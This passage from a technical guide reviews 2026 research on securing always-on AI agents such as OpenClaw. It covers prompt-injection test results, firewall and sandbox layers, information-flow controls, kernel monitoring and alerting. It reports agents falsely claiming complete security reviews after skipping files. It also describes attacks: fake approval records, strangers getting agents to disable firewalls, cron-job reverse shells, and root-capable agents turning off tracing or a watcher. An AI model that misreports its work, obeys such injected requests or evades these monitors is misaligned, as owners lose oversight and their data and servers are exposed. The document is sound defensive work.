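Access controls can block an agent's actions, while logs on a second machine only help an owner reconstruct them. The owner can add these controls in layers, from limits on who can reach the server to approval of single commands. Each layer makes the agent less convenient to use, and tests from 2026 show how much protection several of them give in return.

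### Closed ports and a private network

The outermost control is to close all public ports and manage the server over a private network that only the owner's devices can join. Internet scanners then can't find the gateway, and strangers can't use a flaw like the one in Paperclip that let anyone create an account. A hostile web page may still reach the gateway, because the owner's browser runs on a device inside the network.

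The private network needs its own rules. If the server and the owner's laptop can connect to each other freely, a misled agent can reach the laptop. The owner only needs connections from the laptop to the server.

Closed ports also don't block text that the agent fetches itself. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) divides the risks of such agents into prompt injection, harmful mistakes, malicious extensions and weaknesses in how people deploy the software. Blocking incoming connections helps mainly with the last.

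### Prompt injection behind a firewall

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a March 2026 version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine rented from Amazon. The machine had automatic security updates and a firewall that blocked incoming connections by default but allowed all outgoing ones. The agent had a shell, a Gmail test account, accounts on three chat platforms and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance.

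The test, published in May, consisted of 169 attacks. Each had one of five goals: emailing wallet files to a stranger, turning off the firewall and automatic updates, running an untrusted script, forwarding a summary of the inbox, or sending cryptocurrency. Some attacks hid the request at the end of an ordinary checklist, and others came with a fake record of approvals. An attack counted as successful only if the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged the results, and the researchers also checked evidence such as sent emails and firewall settings.

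| Model | Group chat (15 attacks) | Email (50) | Document on the server (50) | Code repository (4) | Online tutorial (50) | All (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

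In the group chats, the attacker tagged the agent and posted the request. The default settings let any member of a group do this, even someone the owner had never approved. OpenClaw also passed group messages to the model as if the user had written them, whereas it marked emails and web pages as tool results. This weakness is closer to a missing access rule than to a clever injection, and an owner can fix most of it by listing who may address the agent. With the group chats excluded, the success rate falls to 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

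Every group-chat attack succeeded, including the ones aimed at the firewall, the outermost layer. Agents on all five models turned it off when a stranger asked. A firewall on the server protects it only as long as the agent can't run commands as root. The hosting company's firewall is safer because it is outside the machine, but an agent with the hosting token may be able to change that firewall too.

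Zhao and colleagues then added a two-layer defence. The first layer searches incoming text for typical signs of prompt injection, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. The second checks each tool call against fixed rules before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. They tested the defence only with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero.

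The defence rarely interrupted ordinary work. In a separate set of 123 harmless tasks, it held 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. But the custom rules did not cover many of the tools in those tasks, so a stricter setup would interrupt more often. The zero result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers wrote seven of the rules to protect the resources that their own attacks targeted. An attacker with a different goal might find a gap.

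### One user, three users or three machines

The owner of the example company could give each agent its own Linux user instead of letting all three share one. OpenClaw runs commands under the gateway's account, so this would require three gateways, each with its own settings file and only the keys its agent needs. The owner could also rent three small servers.

Suppose an attacker takes control of the email agent with a hostile message. The table shows what the attacker could then reach, assuming that the owner hasn't sandboxed the agents and that only the upkeep agent can use `sudo` once they are separated.

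| Target | One shared user | Separate users | Separate machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox and permission to send | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code and the code host's key | Yes | No | No |
| Root access | Yes | No | No |
| Hosting company's token | Yes | No | No |
| Other agents' instructions and memory files | Can read and rewrite them | No | No |
| Other agents' gateways | Yes, it is the same gateway | Can connect locally but needs a token | Only if network rules allow it, and needs a token |
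| Text that the other agents read | Chat channel, shared folder, gateway messages | Chat channel, shared folder | Chat channel and any storage they still share |
| Memory and processor time that the other agents need | Yes | Yes, unless the owner sets limits | No |
| Any outside address | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Separate user accounts give most of the benefit without extra rent, but they depend on correct file permissions and a single Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel flaw that gives an ordinary user root access would give the attacker the access shown in the first column. On separate machines, the same flaw would expose only the email agent's machine. Small servers are cheap, so cost rarely prevents the use of separate machines.

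The bigger drawback of separate machines is extra work, because the upkeep agent can't maintain the other two servers unless the owner gives it access to them. With that access, the upkeep agent again has power over everything, and the email agent can still send it text through the chat channel. The AgentWorm tests showed that messages alone can be enough to infect another agent, so the owner should also remove the email agent from any channel that the upkeep agent reads.

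None of the three arrangements protects the mailbox, because the email agent needs it for its job.

### Treating the model as an untrusted user

An operating system's kernel checks every request for a file or a network connection, so security doesn't depend on users behaving well. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) proposes building agents the same way. It treats the language model as the untrusted user and the agent software as the kernel. Tools correspond to requests to the kernel, skills to programs, the context to memory, and heartbeats and cron jobs to the scheduler. The agent software would enforce its rules even if an attacker fully controlled the model.

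Pirch and colleagues examined four agents and found that they lacked protections that operating systems have had for decades. For example, an operating system keeps each program's memory separate, but all four agents put the output of every tool into one shared context, where it could influence the next tool call. The agents also ran their file-access checks with the same privileges as the code that handled untrusted input.

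The team then tried 16 attacks on each agent, using the model Qwen3.5-122b. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked.

- All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw.
- NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container and filters its network traffic, fell to 11.
- IronClaw, a version rewritten with security as a priority, fell to 7. Another 4 didn't apply to it.
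- Nanobot, a minimal agent tested with its optional sandbox switched on, also fell to 7, and 1 didn't apply.

Sandboxing worked well against the attacks it was meant to stop. Nanobot blocked all five attempts to access protected files, settings or credentials, and NemoClaw and IronClaw each blocked four. But when asked, all four agents disclosed one user's private data to another and sent an unsolicited message to a third person. A sandbox can't prevent these actions when the agent has legitimate access to both conversations and to the messaging account. A person chatting with the agent could also get three of the four agents to delete entries from their logs.

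The results depend heavily on the model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5.5, successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from 16 to 5. That drop seems too large to fit their claim that the choice of model makes little difference to many of the attacks. But they didn't adapt the failed attacks to the new model, and six of the seven attacks on IronClaw still worked. A better model makes an owner safer, but file permissions are more dependable than its refusals.

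An owner also has to choose between a container and a virtual machine. A container shares its host's kernel, so a kernel flaw or a careless setting can let a program escape. OpenClaw, for example, once passed on risky Docker settings without checking them. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is usually much harder to escape. Pirch and colleagues used virtual machines to reset the agents between attacks, but they didn't compare the two as defences. A VPS is already a virtual machine, but a container is still useful there for keeping an agent away from its gateway's keys.

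### Limits on where data can go

The simplest egress control is a list of outside addresses that the server may contact. Such a list would probably have stopped the tunnel ROME opened during training. But it leaves every listed service open, including any email, chat and code hosts. For example, NemoClaw blocked a visit to an unknown web address but still sent a message to a stranger through Telegram.

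Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, propose limits that depend on what the agent has read. Their program, Flowsh, replaces the agent's ordinary shell. It gives each file and website two labels, one for whether its content is trusted and one for who may read it. Flowsh runs every command in a sandbox, records which files the command opens, and sends its network traffic through a proxy. The command's label ℓ then combines the labels of everything that could have influenced it:

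`ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(sites contacted)`

The operator ⊔ combines labels by keeping the stricter one of each kind. The result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result.

Suppose the email agent reads a stranger's message, which is untrusted but not secret, and then opens an invoice that only the owner and the accountant may see. The combined label is untrusted and permits only the owner and the accountant as readers. In the tests, a command could contact a site if everything it had read was trusted or if the recipient was a permitted reader. The agent could therefore send the invoice to the accountant's server but not to the stranger's. Flowsh stops a forbidden request before it leaves the machine, and the agent can then ask the owner to allow it.

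Flowsh handles file changes differently, because it can still discard them. It holds them in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them or asks for approval. It also stores the labels with the files so that the labels survive restarts, which the RTW-A defence against re-read instructions requires.

In November 2026, Kim and colleagues reported tests with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, such as managing email and finding related research, and on 19 attacks built from those tasks. They ran each task and attack three times. Once hostile text reached the model, they gave the attacker complete control of its output, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection. They compared Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes and with a simpler labelling system that treated all shell output as untrusted and secret.

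| Defence | Tasks finished with an approver | Approvals per finished task | Tasks finished without an approver | Successful attacks without an approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Simpler labelling | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
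| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

The results without an approver matter most for a server that runs overnight. In those runs, Flowsh stopped every attack but finished far fewer tasks than the open sandbox. The losses came entirely from tasks that combined untrusted text with private data, which an agent that answers company email does routinely. Flowsh completed 6 of the 27 runs of these tasks without an approver and 21 with one. It completed all 24 of the other runs either way.

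Flowsh would reduce the share of tasks a coding agent finishes by less. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the agent finished 61.8% with Flowsh and 77.9% in the open sandbox when there was no approver. With an approver, it finished 67.8% with Flowsh and needed 0.4 approvals per finished task, compared with 77.5% and 9.7 approvals in the open sandbox.

Flowsh also slows the agent down. In a separate timing test, a single shell call took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the open sandbox. Whole tasks took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens. When a command finishes, Flowsh ends every process that the command started. This would have stopped the endless scripts that Ash left running in the live test, but it also caused 21 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, on tasks that needed a program to keep running in the background.

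The tests labelled package repositories as trusted, so a malicious package from one would have counted as trusted too. The policy also let a command contact any permitted site if the command had read only trusted data, so an agent that makes a destructive mistake with no attacker involved, as at PocketOS, could still send the destructive request.

### Rules that depend on an action's history

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, apply a similar idea to tool calls of every kind. Their program, FORGE, keeps a graph of which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, including messages between agents. The owner writes rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. One of them is:

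`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)`

One FORGE rule blocks an action if it sends data outside and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. A second rule marks anything that depends on a tainted event as tainted, however long the chain of dependencies. If an email agent read a hostile message and passed a request to a coding agent, FORGE could still connect the coding agent's next action to the original email.

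In one test, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini summarised a document that contained hidden instructions to email top-secret files to an outsider. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent the files in all five trials. It sent none in five trials under each of three FORGE setups, and it finished a harmless version of the task every time. With so few trials, a defence that let 45% of attacks through would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all five.

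The larger test ran GPT-4o, an older model, on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Palumbo and colleagues ran five rounds, each with 949 runs that included an attack and 97 that did not. In the setups below, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
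| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Plus a filter on which tools the agent may use | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| Plus FORGE, rules on each action's source | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| Plus FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The simple tool filter gives most of the protection. Switching from the filter to FORGE's more permissive rules stops about two more attacks per hundred, but the agent finishes 11 fewer harmless tasks per hundred. That loss could be acceptable for an agent with access to a company's bank account, but not for one that collects news.

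Rules can also help an agent do its job. In simulated airline customer service with three newer models, FORGE raised the share of completed tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. When FORGE blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can correct its mistake. The typical check took less than a millisecond.

FORGE's guarantee covers only actions that pass through it. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a program can bypass FORGE by opening a network connection directly. An agent with a shell could write such a program, so the owner of a VPS would also need a sandbox or firewall that the agent can't change.

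### Credentials and backups

The upkeep agent needs to contact the hosting company, so egress control can't protect the hosting account, and the token's permissions have to. A token that could only manage web domains would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. But an agent can still misuse the permissions it has. For example, an email agent that can send replies can also send data to an attacker.

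Short-lived tokens limit how long an attacker can use a stolen one. They help less while the attacker still controls the agent, because the agent can request a new token when the old one expires. Expiry also causes failures, as it did with Utting's scheduled jobs, so owners who use short-lived tokens need an alert for failed renewals.

Another option is to keep the key away from the agent. FORGE can add a key to a web request after the agent makes it, and NemoClaw stores credentials where the agent can't read them directly. A misled agent could still use the key's permissions, but it couldn't give the key to someone else.

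Backups protect against deletion only if the agent can't delete them too. The safest arrangement for a small company is probably a backup machine under a different hosting account that logs in to the agents' server and copies the files, so the agents' server holds no credentials for the backups. The owner should keep copies for longer than a problem is likely to go unnoticed. The owner should also try restoring one from time to time, since backup jobs can fail silently, as they did in Wu's study.

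Restoring a backup can't unsend an email or make leaked data private again. The backup may also contain the attack. If a hostile instruction entered a memory file last week, restoring yesterday's copy brings the instruction back.

### Approval and the people who give it

A person's approval is the last control on irreversible actions, and it works only if that person reads the request. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as prompts accumulate. The high approval rate suggests that users could easily approve a rare harmful request, though it doesn't prove that they make mistakes, because most commands are harmless.

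Fewer approval requests should help. In 39 of the 45 attack runs with an approver, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack itself, so no harmless requests came before it. However, the approver in these tests was idealised and never made a mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the extra information helps real people decide correctly.

The approval also has to reach the software by a route that the model can't imitate. Several of the LivePI attacks included a claim that someone had already approved the action, and an agent that reads such a claim in an email has no reliable way to check it. OpenClaw's "Always allow" option applies one approval to every later run of a job, whereas FORGE can require a recorded approval and tie it to one session. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a group of agents that research drug side effects. The agents made 40 unauthorised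 database queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and their answers were correct in every run either way. FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

The example company's owner would also have to be awake to approve actions. In the Flowsh tests, tasks that combined untrusted text with private data needed about 2.5 approvals each. If the email agent handled 20 such tasks overnight, it would need around 50 approvals, and most of the work would wait until morning. It would be more practical for the agent to write drafts and for the owner to review and send them together. Customers would wait longer for a reply, but a person would see every email before it was sent. The upkeep agent rarely needs to delete a disk or add an SSH key, so the owner could reasonably approve each of those requests individually.

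### Official guidance

On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents, according to CISA (2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The example company's upkeep agent breaks this advice because it has root access and the hosting token. The email agent probably does too, because a company's mailbox is sensitive.

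The agencies also warn against keys that never change or that several agents share, and against software that checks permissions only when it starts. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because it has write access to the whole disk. A separate user account without access to the logs would have protected them even if the agent had misjudged the request.

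They also suggest considering simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. A short script can warn the owner about a full disk without using a language model, so malicious instructions in a log entry can't make it do anything else.

The US standards institute NIST is working on more detailed rules through *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to different uses of AI. The project's concept paper, released in August 2025, proposed versions for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026, the project page listed no finished version for either. The general catalogue already covers the server itself, including who may log in and what each account may do.

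## Tests of monitoring for agents that run continuously

Even a well-restricted agent can misuse some of its permissions, and the owner needs records to notice when it does. Scheduled jobs make misuse hard to notice because an agent can create one in seconds and the harm may come hours later, after the conversation has ended.

### One cron job in five kinds of record

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind. An attacker gets an agent to write a script and add it to the server's crontab, a file that lists commands to run at set times. An hour later, when the agent may no longer be running, the system's cron program runs the script, which connects to the attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands on the server.

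| Record | When the agent creates the job | When the job runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trace | The request and the command that added the job | Nothing |
| Host log of processes and files | The process that changed the crontab | The script starting and opening a connection |
| Network log | Usually nothing unusual | A connection to an unfamiliar address every hour |
| Model provider's billing record | Tokens for that turn | Nothing, because the script doesn't call the model |
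| Hosting company's audit log | Nothing | Nothing, unless the script uses the hosting token |

The first two rows are based on Bao and colleagues' analysis, and the others on what each service can observe. The host log covers both halves of the attack if the owner has turned on that kind of logging, but it lacks the request that led to the job, so an owner can't easily tell a malicious crontab entry from a backup job that someone asked for.

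If the agent uses OpenClaw's own scheduler to start a new turn later, that run appears in the trace and on the model provider's bill. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) ran a February version of OpenClaw on a Linux virtual machine and compared copies of the disk before and after each action. They found a list of jobs, a run history for each job and full session transcripts. But the same request for a reminder sometimes created a cron job and sometimes changed the heartbeat checklist, `HEARTBEAT.md`, so an owner who checked only the job list would have missed some scheduled work. In current versions, the owner still has to check both.

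The version they tested also deleted its runtime logs after 24 hours. A tool call that appears in those logs but not in the transcript may mean that someone has altered the transcript. An owner who investigated a Friday incident on Monday could no longer compare the two.

The transcripts include only as much of the model's reasoning as the provider returns, which for Claude and Gemini was a summary. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable record of what frontier models are doing.

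### Matching a process to an agent and a session

Suppose the example company's owner notices an hourly connection to an unknown address. Using the host log, the owner can trace the connection to the script, and the script to the Linux account that all three agents share. The owner then has to identify both the agent and the session, because the message that caused the problem could be in any of the agent's conversations.

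OpenClaw gives each run and tool call an identifier, which Gruber and Hilgert used to match transcripts with runtime logs. Linux doesn't record these identifiers, so investigators have to match a transcript with the host log by time and command text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

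In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running each session in its own container with its own tracing program. They checked 30 sessions, run three at a time, and none of the 8,240 recorded events was in the wrong session's log.

Their method doesn't cover agent programs that started before the tracing did, or agents that run directly on a shared machine. OpenClaw on a VPS often fits both descriptions. The owner could start the tracing first, then run a separate gateway for each agent as its own Linux service. This would show which agent took an action, but the owner would still have to match the action to a session by time, because one gateway handles many sessions.

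### Tracing from inside the kernel

Several research tools match these records automatically using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. These programs can observe processes without any change to the agent's code.

The best-known monitoring tool is AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which captures both an agent's unencrypted exchanges with the model and its activity on the server. It links the two by tracing each process back to the agent that started it, looking for activity within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and matching file names, web addresses and commands in the response with those in the server activity. A second language model then checks the combined record for problems.

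In one test, a software project's instructions sent a coding agent to a web page where hidden text told the agent to send the server's list of user accounts to an outsider. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. In another test, AgentSight followed six coding agents and found that some were delaying each other by locking the same files. AgentSight slowed the agents' work by 2.9% on average. These tests show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many attacks it misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

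AgentSight would miss the second half of the cron attack, because the agent didn't start the cron program and an hour's delay is far too long to match events by time. Bao and colleagues therefore built AgentLoupe, which labels each file an agent writes with the model exchange that led to it. Any process that later opens or runs the file inherits the label. In their test, this connected the hourly script to the original request.

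AgentLoupe also linked a session that wrote a hostile command into `AGENTS.md` to a later session that read the command and ran it. These are the same write, read and act steps that Zha and Wang describe for persistent carriers. AgentLoupe slowed three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues tested only these two attacks and haven't measured how often the labels are wrong or missing. On the example company's server, where the agents constantly exchange files, the labels might connect so many actions that they would help little.

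*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks only processes and ordinary files. It recovered a chain of events that was missing from the agent's own trace, with a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%, but it doesn't record what anyone asked the agent to do. Other tools, including *ActPlane* (2026) and Argus, block actions at the same level. Argus stopped 74.1% of attacks on average in the tests reported in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026).

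Cui and colleagues assume that an attacker hasn't gained control of the kernel, but the example company's upkeep agent can use `sudo`, so it could probably turn the tracing off. If it did, only records already copied off the server would be useful.

### Which attacks appear in which record

King and colleagues measured how much combining the agent's records with the kernel's improves attack detection. They collected 4,047 sessions of Claude Haiku 4.5 running in Claude Code, with 12 kinds of attack, and tested ten detectors on the agent's records, the kernel's records and both together. The scores below, averaged across the detectors, are the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

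| Attack | Agent's records | Kernel's records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tampering with an audit log | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Running a malicious shell command | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Planting an attack for a later stage | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Manipulating the agent through retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The agent's records are of little help in detecting the secret copying of credentials, which never appears in the conversation. Manipulation through retrieved text is hard to detect from server activity because it causes nothing unusual there. The results for audit logs and delayed attacks are less certain because they come from only 11 and 24 attack sessions, respectively.

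An owner can't get these results just by installing an ordinary server monitor. Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, scored about 0.57 with its default rules, which suit ordinary servers better than agents. The scores in the table are for kinds of attack the detectors had seen before. When King and colleagues tested the detectors on new kinds, combining the records gave the best result for seven of the ten. The detectors examined finished sessions, so on a real server their warnings would have come after the harm.

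### Token-Flow Firewall

Checking an action before it happens can prevent harm, but it also delays the agent. *Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes TokenWall, a program that uses a large model only for difficult cases to limit the delay. It examines text just before the text enters an agent's memory, reaches a tool, changes who the agent acts for or leaves the server.

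Fixed rules first search for signs of danger, such as passwords and destructive commands, and block a few clear violations. A small language model, which can run on the owner's machine, then examines the rest. It can allow the text, block it, remove the dangerous part or ask the owner. A larger model decides cases that are uncertain or could cause serious harm.

Wang and colleagues tested TokenWall on OpenClaw with 88 attacks and 38 harmless cases. They also tested OpenGuardrails, which relies on rules, and ClawKeeper, which uses a second agent to supervise the first.

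| Measure | OpenGuardrails | ClawKeeper | TokenWall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45.5% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Attacks referred to a person | 0% | 69.3% | 33.0% |
| Harmless cases that could proceed | 100% | 92.1% | 97.4% |
| Harmless cases referred to a person | 0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Average time per attack | 0.67 s | 64.3 s | 16.9 s |
| Added delay per harmless case | 0 s | 5.75 s | 0.69 s |

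TokenWall let 11 attacks through and ClawKeeper 13, a difference too small to show that TokenWall is better at stopping attacks. TokenWall works faster and interrupts the owner less, but it still referred a third of the attacks to a person, who might not answer until morning if the server is unattended.

TokenWall stopped one of the 38 harmless cases, a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 14%.

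Both of TokenWall's models contribute to the result. Without the larger model, the attack success rate rose to 20.4%. Without the small model, TokenWall sent 94.3% of attack cases to the larger one instead of 15.9%, and the average time rose to 74.7 seconds. A bigger local model reduced the attack success rate to 9.7%, but a VPS without a graphics processor might run it slowly.

Wang and colleagues don't give the cost in money. In a separate comparison, TokenWall unnecessarily sent a quarter of harmless or low-risk cases to the larger model. At that rate, a server making 4,000 tool calls a day could need about 1,000 extra calls to a paid model. The short delay for the 38 harmless cases suggests the real number would often be lower.

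TokenWall assumes that an attacker can't run code outside the agent's normal path, but a script started by cron runs outside that path. TokenWall might stop the agent from creating the cron job, but it wouldn't examine what the script did later.

### ClawKeeper's measurements and demonstrations

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, March 2026) combines three kinds of protection for OpenClaw. Safety skills give the agent written rules, a plugin scans its settings and keeps logs, and a separate OpenClaw agent called the Watcher monitors the first agent's sessions and can make it pause. The Watcher can run on the same server or on another one.

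The main test used 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories. Two people read the traces and judged whether ClawKeeper had stopped each attack without disrupting legitimate work. It succeeded against 123 attacks, with a success rate between 85% and 90% in every category. Wang and colleagues later found a similar success rate on different attacks. Liu and colleagues didn't use a separate set of harmless tasks, so their results don't include a false-alarm rate. In Wang and colleagues' test, ClawKeeper referred two-thirds of harmless cases to a person, which would be a heavy burden for an owner who wants an agent to work overnight.

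Liu and colleagues also describe several demonstrations. In one, the Watcher stopped an agent told to keep retrying a failed command. In another, a scan of 228 logged events found an earlier attempt to make the agent ignore its safety rules. These examples show what the functions do, but not how often they would work, because each is a single successful run.

The Watcher is harder for a misled agent to disable than a safety skill is, but it gets its information from a plugin inside the agent it supervises. An agent that can change its own settings might interrupt that connection. If the two run on the same server, a supervised agent with root access could also stop the Watcher. The owner would therefore need another machine to send an alert whenever the Watcher stops receiving data.

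### What an agent can prove by auditing itself

In one of ClawKeeper's demonstrations, a daily cron job makes the agent audit its own server for unusual processes, outside connections and changed files, then send the owner a report. This is convenient, but the owner can't rely on the report if the agent itself is unreliable.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service, to agents built on twelve models. They checked the tool calls to see which files each agent had read, and counted a file as read even if the agent had seen only one distinctive line of it. Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

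Agents that skipped files but claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Nobody had attacked these agents or told them to hide anything, so a hostile instruction could make a self-audit even less reliable. Agents' reports on their own work can also leave out most of what they did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), such reports mentioned only about one action in eleven.

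A self-audit can still provide leads. If the agent reports an unfamiliar cron job, the owner can look for it. But a clean report doesn't prove that the server is clean, and a misled agent could cancel the audit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could tell an agent to remove its safety skills.

The output of a fixed script that lists the jobs and files is better evidence, especially if the script runs from another machine. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites similar advice from Hasan and Biswas, who recommend tying agents' status reports to records of commands, changes to files and checks of the system's actual state.

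### 1,200 false alerts for one real one

The example company's three agents run 144 scheduled turns a day. If the owner spent one minute reading each, it would take almost two and a half hours a day, not counting turns started by messages. The owner will therefore probably want software to read the traces.

Suppose the agents make 4,000 tool calls a day and one call a month is harmful. An automatic monitor detects 95% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Over 30 days, the expected results are:

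`false alerts = 119,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,200`

`true alerts = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95`

The owner would get about 40 false alerts a day and roughly one real alert a month. Each alert would have less than a 0.1% chance of being real, so the owner would have good reason to ignore alerts. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave 12 false alerts a month, which one person could check.

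TokenWall's 38 harmless cases are far too few to establish that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. To show this with 95% confidence, a test would need about 30,000 harmless calls with no false alarms. The example server makes that many calls in about a week, so the owner could run the test there, although someone would have to confirm that the calls were harmless.

The owner could also limit the monitor to the most dangerous actions, such as deleting data, adding an SSH key or creating a scheduled job. At 20 such actions a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce only six false alerts a month. But the monitor would miss harm done through ordinary-looking actions, such as sending an email with the wrong attachment.

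### A minimum design for the example server

Given this arithmetic, alerts based on simple facts, such as a new job or a missing report, are preferable to having a model judge every tool call. The design below assumes that each agent has its own Linux account and gateway, so that the owner can tell from the host log which agent acted. Alerts should go to the owner's phone, because the email agent can read the company's mailbox.

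A second machine should receive copies of the agent traces, gateway logs, host logs and records of outgoing connections. The copies should leave the agents' server within seconds, since an agent with root access can erase anything that hasn't left yet. That server should be able to add records to the second machine but not change or delete old ones. Both machines need accurate clocks, and the second one should alert the owner if records stop arriving. It also needs good protection, because the traces contain private messages and sometimes passwords.

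The owner also needs an inventory of scheduled work. A daily script should list OpenClaw's jobs and heartbeat checklists, every account's crontab, and the system's timers and services. It should also list long-running processes, which would reveal scripts like the ones Ash left running in the live test. The second machine can compare the results with a list the owner has approved and report any difference. Legitimate new jobs will also cause alerts, but this shouldn't happen often on a small server.

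Monitoring should alert the owner when expected work doesn't happen. Each heartbeat or scheduled job can send a short signal to the second machine when it finishes. If an agent with a 30-minute heartbeat sends nothing for 75 minutes, it has missed at least two runs, and the second machine can alert the owner. This alert would have revealed Utting's expired login the same morning instead of two days later. A signal shows only that a program finished, so important jobs also need a check of the result, such as whether today's backup exists and has a plausible size.

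Each agent should have its own key for the model, so that the provider's usage records show how much each agent spends. The owner should set a daily spending limit where the provider offers one, and an alert for an unusual number of tokens or calls. A dollar limit alone could miss a cheap loop, such as the heartbeat loop that cost $1.29. The hosting account also needs a limit, because an agent with the account's token could rent more servers. These limits can interrupt legitimate work, but the missing signals would then alert the owner.

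Messages between agents need their own record of the sender, recipient, session, time and full text. For files in the shared folder, the record should show which agent wrote each version and which agents opened it. The owner could then follow a stranger's request from the email agent to the coding agent, even if each agent's own actions looked harmless. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) similarly argues for preserving the whole sequence of steps, including what an agent retrieved and which person it consulted, because harm can come from their combination.

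### Stopping everything

Closing the chat or stopping the gateway doesn't stop a script that is already running in the background. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, services and scheduled tasks also restarted copies of a worm after someone had stopped them. The example company's owner should therefore have a written procedure and carry it out from a separate device:

1. Revoke the hosting token. An agent that still has it might undo the next step or delete the server.
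2. Use the hosting company's firewall to block all traffic except the owner's own connection.
3. Revoke the keys for the model, mailbox, code host and chat services, and sign out any open sessions. A thief may already have copied the keys, so blocking the server's traffic isn't enough.
4. Copy the disk to preserve the evidence.
5. Stop the gateways and prevent them from restarting. Then remove the agents' scheduled jobs and services, and end their background processes.
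6. Remove unfamiliar SSH keys from the server and from any other machine the agents could log in to.
7. Check from outside that the server has stopped making connections and that every service rejects the old keys.

If an attacker may have had root access, the owner should build a new server instead of trusting the cleaned one. The old server's tools could give false results, and a hidden job could start again later.

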